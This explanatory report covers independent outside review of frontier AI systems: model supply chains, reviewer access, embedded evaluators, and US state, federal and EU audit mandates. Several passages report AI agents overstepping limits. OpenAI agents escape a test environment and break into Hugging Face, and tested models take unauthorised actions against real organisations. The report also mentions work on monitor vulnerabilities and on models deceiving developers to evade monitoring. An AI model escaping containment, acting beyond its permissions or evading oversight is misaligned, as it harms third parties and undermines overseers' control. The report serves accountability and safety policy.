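# Independent outside review of frontier AI deployments and model supply chains

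## What an outside review examines and who carries it out

In an outside review of a frontier AI system, people who do not belong to the company behind the system examine both the system and the company. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, defines these as models no more than a year behind the best. The company under review, called the developer, either trains such a model or builds a product on one. The practice is only a few years old. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dates its own use of outside testers to the launch of GPT-4.

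An outside review examines whether the deployed system is as safe as the developer claims and whether it consists of the parts the developer declared. A system may behave well in every test and still contain a model from a supplier the developer didn't name, and a complete and accurate list of parts doesn't make a system safe. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures what a system or organisation is like, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. Checking safety requires both, while checking the parts is almost entirely verification.

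A reader cannot answer either question from published documents, because the developer writes them and chooses what goes in. Brundage and colleagues point out that these documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. As for a model's parts, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, although the company's system card (the safety document it issues with a model) names the broad kinds of source.

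### The parts of a deployed system

A coding assistant sold by subscription, for example, starts with training data: text, code and images from the public web, from partners under licence, from users and from people paid to write examples. A long training run on this data produces a base model, a network of numerical weights that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. The company selling the assistant may have trained the base model itself, licensed it, or downloaded one whose weights another company had published.

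Further training turns the base model into something a customer can use. The model learns partly by imitating good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o-series models describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the working-out that a model writes before it answers. Some of the training examples may be outputs of another model, called a teacher. The finished product doesn't run the teacher or contain a separate file for it, so the teacher is easy to leave off a list of parts, deliberately or by accident.

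Other parts run each time a customer types a request. Safety classifiers, usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and block some of them. A router picks which model responds, so that a simple question can go to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model. Tools let the model act. For example, the o-series models can search the web, crop an image or run Python code while they reason. The last part is hosting, the machines and serving software that run all of this, which often belong to yet another company.

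Each of these components has a provenance, which covers who made it, what it was made from, and what anyone changed afterwards. A weakness in a component near the start of the supply chain reaches every product further down. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

### Deployment, and the limits of testing a model by itself

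Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether the users are the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. Use by staff is called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues include it in their definition, which says a company deploys a system by making it available for "direct, economically relevant use by internal or external parties", whether or not the company trained the model.

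A review should cover internal deployment because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to a few customers. Testing the public product reveals little about these systems. In January 2025, a post in METR's *Updates* argued that testing before public release is an inadequate framework for managing risk. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The risk materialized in 2026, when AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites before anyone had bought the models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

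A bare model is the weights alone, responding to prompts without added tools or safeguards. Testing it is worthwhile, but the results can overstate or understate the risk of the deployed product. The bare model may comply with a dangerous request that a classifier in the product would have blocked. It may also fail at a task that it could complete with a browser, a place to run code and many attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with a prompt that imitated a user's question. That setup leaves out most of what an agent does.

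Test results also depend on the model's settings. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, which cover the vast majority of use, and capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper bound. Both choices are defensible, but the two sets of figures describe the same models under different conditions. Some cyber tests also deliberately lower the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) cautions that these tests measure underlying capability and do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public deployments.

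Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an abstraction error, meaning that the reviewer examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. In their account, the whole includes digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. In October 2026, METR reported on a test of something other than the model. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, which testing the model alone would not have exposed because the flaws were in the monitoring.

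### Three meanings of "undisclosed"

When someone calls a component undisclosed, the word may describe any of three situations, and they call for different responses.

In the mildest cases, the developer shows reviewers something it keeps from the public. OpenAI lends some testers "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer any request, however harmful, and are sensibly withheld from the public. Developers also withhold evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied heavily on unpublished material in its February 2026 risk report, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but had not reviewed whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate. The public can take some comfort that a reviewer saw part of the evidence,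 but the review should not be read as approval of the secrecy.

A developer may also withhold a component from the reviewers themselves. Anthropic does not share its models' network architecture even with the METR staff who now work inside the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds it because evaluators may also work for competitors, but will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. METR knows that it lacks this information. A gap that reviewers do not know about is far worse, because they will write their conclusions as though they had seen everything. The highest assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues aims to rule out such deception, but they consider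 that level out of reach for now.

Developers do not know about some of the components in their own models. Nobody at a company has read all of a web-scale training set, and some of the text in it came from other companies' models. A contractor hired to write examples may have used a chatbot to write them. A firm that licenses a base model inherits any omissions from its supplier's list of components. In each case, the developer can sign a false list in good faith. Questioning staff will not reveal the error, because they believe the list too. Only testing the components or tracing records back to the supplier could reveal it.

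In a review, a component is undisclosed if the developer omitted or misdescribed it in its declarations to those entitled to know. A helpful-only model that the reviewers have been given does not count. Architecture withheld from reviewers counts only if the terms of the review entitled them to see it. Machine-written examples from a contractor count if the developer declared them as human work, even if the developer was not hiding anything.

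### How far into a model a reviewer can see

With black-box access, a reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Much useful access falls between the two. OpenAI reports in its 2025 account of external testing that several organisations could read GPT-5's chain of thought, where a tester may spot deliberate underperformance that isn't visible in the final answer. Testers in biology and cybersecurity received the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Neither arrangement required OpenAI to hand over the weights.

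Outside reviewers are beginning to do white-box work inside a developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an agreement under which Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), is to analyse model internals at OpenAI. But even complete access to the weights can't fully answer the question about parts, because weights don't record which data or which teacher model produced them. To find that out, a reviewer needs purchase records, training logs and conversations with the people who ran the training.

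### The kinds of reviewer

**Expert panels** are groups of people appointed individually for their expertise who reach a joint opinion or decision. A developer or a government may appoint one. In September 2026, California's governor assembled a panel to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. That panel advises on rules and does not examine individual deployments. OpenAI used a looser arrangement for GPT-5 and its ChatGPT Agent. Specialists tested a helpful-only model on their own biological scenarios and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI took their scores into account but made the deployment decision itself.

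**Contracted evaluators** are organisations that a developer engages for a defined piece of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts this work by function in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Some evaluators check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method and reasoning. Others try to reach the same conclusion using their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. A third group adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which the Forum acknowledges is less about evaluating safety claims. Readers should therefore find out which kind of work an evaluator did before counting its involvement as a check. The Forum says it is describing current practice among its members, since no prescribed standards exist.

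The information contracted evaluators see depends on the engagement. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Evaluators' findings are advisory and sometimes made public, and the developer has much of the control over whether they are adopted or published. OpenAI pays its assessors or gives them free use of its models, regardless of the result, and its standard terms require them to get written approval before publishing. The advice can still have an effect. After outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become in the hands of malicious users, the company changed the final procedure, listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

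**Embedded evaluators** work inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. In October 2026, six METR employees began working at Anthropic, with company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission, subject to narrow redactions that they can dispute in public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. An important difference is that Anthropic itself invited METR and could presumably decline to invite it again.

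Outside review can involve quite different amounts of access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". In November, the company announced METR, Goodfire and two AI safety groups, Apollo Research and Transluce, as its own embedded assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz remarked that this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, since working inside the company does not make someone a reviewer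 if their main task is to help with the product.

All four will work on alignment (whether a model pursues what its developer intends) and on safeguards. Their announced tasks do not include checking a list of components. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers source code, training data and technical documentation, which would greatly help anyone who tried to check such a list.

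**Government institutes** answer to a state. Developers most often mention the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers on safety, that it had worked with both institutes and that its outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the two institutes has found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in classified areas, so state bodies may be better placed to do this testing.

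**Licensed auditors** would be recognized through a public register or credential, though a developer may still choose and pay them. They mostly do not exist yet. California enacted a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential in September 2026 but did not require developers to commission audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These audits test whether a company's internal controls meet state law, so a clean result would show a customer that the controls comply but would not establish that the product is safe.

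## Who can order a review and what powers the reviewers have

Who orders a review determines what reviewers can see and what happens if the developer refuses. In 2026, most reviews of frontier systems still depend on the developer's consent. Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest developers to commission an annual audit from 2028. The European Union can demand documents and model access from an unwilling developer. Two companies have also tried including an expert panel in a contract.

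| Mandate | Who starts the review | May the developer refuse? | What reviewers can compel | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge or accord | The developer | Yes | Nothing | Whoever the developer agrees to |
| White House pre-release framework | The developer, by submitting a model | Yes | Unknown, since the text is private | US officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | The statute, once a year from 2028 | No, but it hires the auditor | Access under the statute's rules | The developer, with legal duties to report and publish |
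| EU AI Act | The European Commission, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel | No, on pain of fines | Documents, information and access to the model | The Commission |
| Microsoft and OpenAI contract (2025) | OpenAI, by declaring that it has built AGI | Only by breaking the contract | Terms not public | The two companies |

### Reviews that depend on consent

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as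 well as finished models. Amodei argued for starting with promises because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

Anthropic committed to this step, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman did not endorse the whole plan in his reply. The plan also called for coordination between companies and between governments. Elon Musk of xAI wrote three words of support and proposed no policy.

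On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so a company can skip its audit without breaking the law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed such initiatives but thinks they fall short. He argues that one company going back on its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

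A developer that consents to a review also sets the terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The public learned more than it would have without the investigation, but the researchers had no power to extend their stay or insist on querying the model.

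A developer that consents to testing of one model can also refuse it for the next. That same July, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model, giving them internet access and turning off important safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Semafor gives no reason for the refusal and does not connect it with the July tests.

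Anthropic broke no rule by refusing to hand over a model, because no British law requires developers to do so. The refusal raised fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier AI. On the day of Semafor's report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute that had reviewed the security incidents at OpenAI. Under a voluntary system, a developer can turn down a government's reviewers and invite others it prefers.

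### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to write it, and in early August they briefed a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

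Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Nobody had clearly defined which capabilities count as state-of-the-art or what counts as a national security risk. A developer may submit such a model up to 30 days before release, in as close to finished form as possible, and officials from across the administration will review it. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a benchmarking process that may be classified.

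The framework goes further than most voluntary schemes in controlling access to the model during the review. The model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of it. That would restrict internal deployment, at least for a month. But the framework appears to leave out open-weight models altogether, so it would not cover the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. American companies that publish their weights do not know whether they may submit a model.

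More than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that they want the government to share the parameters of its review process and involve Congress. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

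There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and some of the questions would help an attacker. Hiding which models are covered, who examines them and who gets early access is much harder to defend. The secrecy may also defeat the scheme's purpose. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

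### Audits required by statute

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so no developer has yet been audited under it.

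The Illinois law applies to only a few companies. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) puts the financial threshold at over $500 million, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California and New York. Each covered developer must publish a framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its systems, uses third-party evaluations and handles the risks of internal use. Auditors' access no longer depends on developers' goodwill, because the law sets rules for it and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

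Developers must also send the Illinois emergency management agency regular summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

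A compliance audit is weaker when the developer writes much of the standard, because a company could get a clean result by following a vague framework. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". An auditor working from the first document could miss a breach of the second.

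Illinois built on **California's SB 53**, which has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and, when they release a model, state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks. They can comply by stating that none did. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires an independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

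SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but defines them narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, and tampering with or theft of its weights, only when they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

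The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in a test, and Goyal and colleagues say it triggered no mandatory report. A regulator that waits for a reportable incident before asking questions would not have asked about it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That move is the most important difference between the three laws for anyone checking whether a developer's statements are true.

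California has instead approached audits by regulating the auditors. Two bills introduced in 2025 set out the ideas. AB 1405 provided for a public register where AI auditors would enrol. SB 813 would have let the state authorize private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. In September 2026 the state enacted a register and a voluntary credential, which organize the supply of auditors but do not create demand for them.

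**The FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) would make audits compulsory nationwide. It was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, and its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

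The duties grow with the size of the company, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuseonx. Large developers would publish a risk framework and undergo annual audits of whether they follow it, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when staff use the model internally.

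This last duty addresses the weakness of a pure compliance audit, which a company can pass by keeping a weak promise. It also requires a much harder judgement, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but there is no agreed method for deciding whether those tests are enough.

H.R. 9925 is still a bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. It would override some state law, so its passage could affect the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

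### Whether private companies should do the verifying

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would license private verifiers and set their qualifications. Fathom, a think tank, has made the fullest case for this arrangement. Shana Mansbach, its vice president of strategy and communications, argued at a panel in February 2026 that governments lack the technical staff to examine frontier systems and that conventional regulation cannot keep up with them. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) records her proposal that regulators decide on outcomes, such as child safety or the ability to control a system, and authorized private organisations work out how to test for them. Competition would give these organisations a reason to keep improving their tests.

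Mansbach gives developers three reasons to take part. A court would presume that a certified developer had met a heightened standard of care unless someone proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). Certification could also make a product insurable when insurers are refusing to cover many AI products, and it could win over customers, as safety marks on electrical goods do. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese legal scholar on the same panel, doubted that executives would seek verification without a clear economic benefit, and suggested that governments could supply one by buying only verified systems.

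Verifiers might instead compete on leniency, because the developer pays the verifier and can take its business elsewhere. A verifier that rejects one model from a company with billions in revenue may lose that company's work for years. Customers cannot easily tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. The legal presumption makes the problem worse because it rewards the developer for passing even an undemanding examination. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers similarly chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded their securities, and many of the highest ratings proved worthless.

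Licensing can restrain developers from shopping for a lenient verifier if the licensing authority regularly rechecks verifiers' work and revokes licences. H.R. 9925 includes rules on conflicts of interest and has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Increasing capacity can weaken independence, however. The amuseonx newsletter warns that only a handful of firms will qualify, leaving new developers to wait months for an appointment, and argues for more verifiers. That would shorten the wait, but it would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

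Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would avoid the problem by having the government review the most advanced models. According to the newsletter, he has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, while OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act. A public agency has no clients to lose, but it would need to hire the experts whom Mansbach says governments lack, and a single office can also become a bottleneck. In a private system, the better protection would be to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers, which neither the Illinois law nor, as described, the federal bill does.

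### Expert bodies with public powers

The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal way to set off an official investigation. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects for their current scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. They sit as individuals, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish declarations of their interests.

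The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, under Article 90. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", a class that carries extra duties. Any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to meet that test. The second ground is useful when a developer has not disclosed how large its model is. An alert must name a contact point at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

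An alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything. If it decides to act, it has two main tools for finding out more.

- **Demanding documents and information.** Article 91 lets the Commission require the technical documentation that developers must keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request on its behalf, if it shows that the information is necessary and proportionate for its work.
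- **Evaluating the model.** Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model when the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, including members of the panel. It can require access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

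The developer must supply what the Commission asks for and can be fined for breaching either article. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use them. As written, they are much stronger than anything in the American laws. An Illinois auditor works for the company and examines it once a year, whereas the Commission can start a review whenever it has grounds, choose its own experts, and test the model as well as check the paperwork.

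The panel's weakness is that it depends on the Commission at every step. It cannot enter a company, question staff or demand documents itself. If it suspects a hidden risk, it may have only public evidence to justify an alert, because it can get better evidence only after the Commission agrees to request it. The results also go to the Commission, and these articles give the public no right to read them.

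### A panel created by contract

Private parties can create an expert panel too. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

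The panel was meant to settle a question that neither company could judge impartially, since OpenAI stood to gain from making the declaration and Microsoft from disputing it. But it would have answered to the two companies and decided a commercial question. It had no mandate to assess whether the system was safe, and the public had no right to see its reasoning. Like any contractual mandate, the panel's could last only as long as both parties wanted it to. An amendment in April 2026 reportedly fixed the revenue payments through 2030 whatever progress OpenAI made, which removed the main reason to convene the panel.

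### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for a federal law. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and three of the principles concern outside review. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* covers the essay in detail.

Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far granted voluntarily. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model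 that posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow clear procedures when doing so.

The other two principles concern the pace of development. One would bar a model much more capable than its predecessors from helping to develop the next generation for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. The other would let authorities stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Outside reviewers would matter here too, because someone has to establish when a model crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards kept up.

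Amodei disagrees with Fathom on liability. Mowshowitz quotes his view that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Without a legal reward for passing, a developer has less reason to shop for a lenient verifier. It also has less reason to volunteer for verification, but this matters little if the law requires testing. Amodei would also let states go further than the federal minimum, which would leave room for laws such as the one in Illinois.

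Anthropic's changing proposals make it hard to know how much weight to give the November essay. In June 2026, the company proposed compulsory third-party testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In October, Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The November essay returned to the broader standard of unacceptable risk.

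Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models case by case could give approval to companies that proceed dangerously. If they are right, stronger legal powers would give reviewers access but no standard for what counts as safe. Those powers are still worth having, because reviewers can check many of a developer's factual claims even when they cannot predict what its model will do.

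Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could pass a bill but that the White House might not welcome it. Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks those votes would be hard to find without weakening the rules. His list of measures that might attract such majorities includes whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports to Congress, but not independent audits.

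## Choosing reviewers and keeping them independent

A developer can influence a review without editing the report, by choosing reviewers who are unlikely to cause trouble, paying them well, offering one of them a job, or declining to invite them back. Even honest reviewers know that their next review may depend on the developer's goodwill. Rules on appointment and payment can weaken these pressures, but most such rules in frontier AI are voluntary.

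### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators wrote many of the current rules. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and staff of Transluce and METR.

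The letter has five conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes the terms of the group's own agreement, so readers can compare them with the letter's conditions.

| Condition | What the signatories want | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. No frontier company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or pays them according to their findings | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
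| Different viewpoints | Several expert organisations, free to say where they disagree with each other or with company staff | One of four organisations that OpenAI selected |
| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms, with narrow, temporary redactions and direct contact with the board | Transluce may report refused requests and approach a board committee, but OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
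| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | A procedure for disputes, but no published protection from lawsuits |
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data | Selected models and records, which Transluce says are not comparable to employee-level access |

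The forum had already published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its main terms on independence. Under these terms, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. One checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

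The letter links to three early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used it for a mental health evaluation, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, adopted it in its principles. METR also filled in the checklist for a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. The standard these groups follow was written by evaluators. Bak-Coleman complains that it leaves out the large literature on conflicts of interest and that about a third of its 39 references are to the forum's own work.

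### Who selects and who pays

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts regard as a threat to independence. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for holding this power over many of its assessors' teams.

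A developer that can veto reviewers has good reason to keep out someone who might leak its weights, but it could also use the veto against a researcher known for harsh reports. Evaluators could limit this by asking for a written reason for every rejection and publishing the number of rejections. A stronger protection would be for an outside body to appoint the reviewers, as the European Commission does for the EU's scientific panel.

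Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm whose staff will be its first embedded evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR, another evaluator, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and Anthropic discussed having METR cover its own costs.

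Evaluators that refuse developers' money become dependent on donors, who may have interests of their own. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman objects that billionaires and their foundations link the forum's members to the industry. A donor with shares in a developer has less direct influence over a report than a client who commissioned it. But readers can judge that influence only if evaluators name their donors and the donors disclose their holdings.

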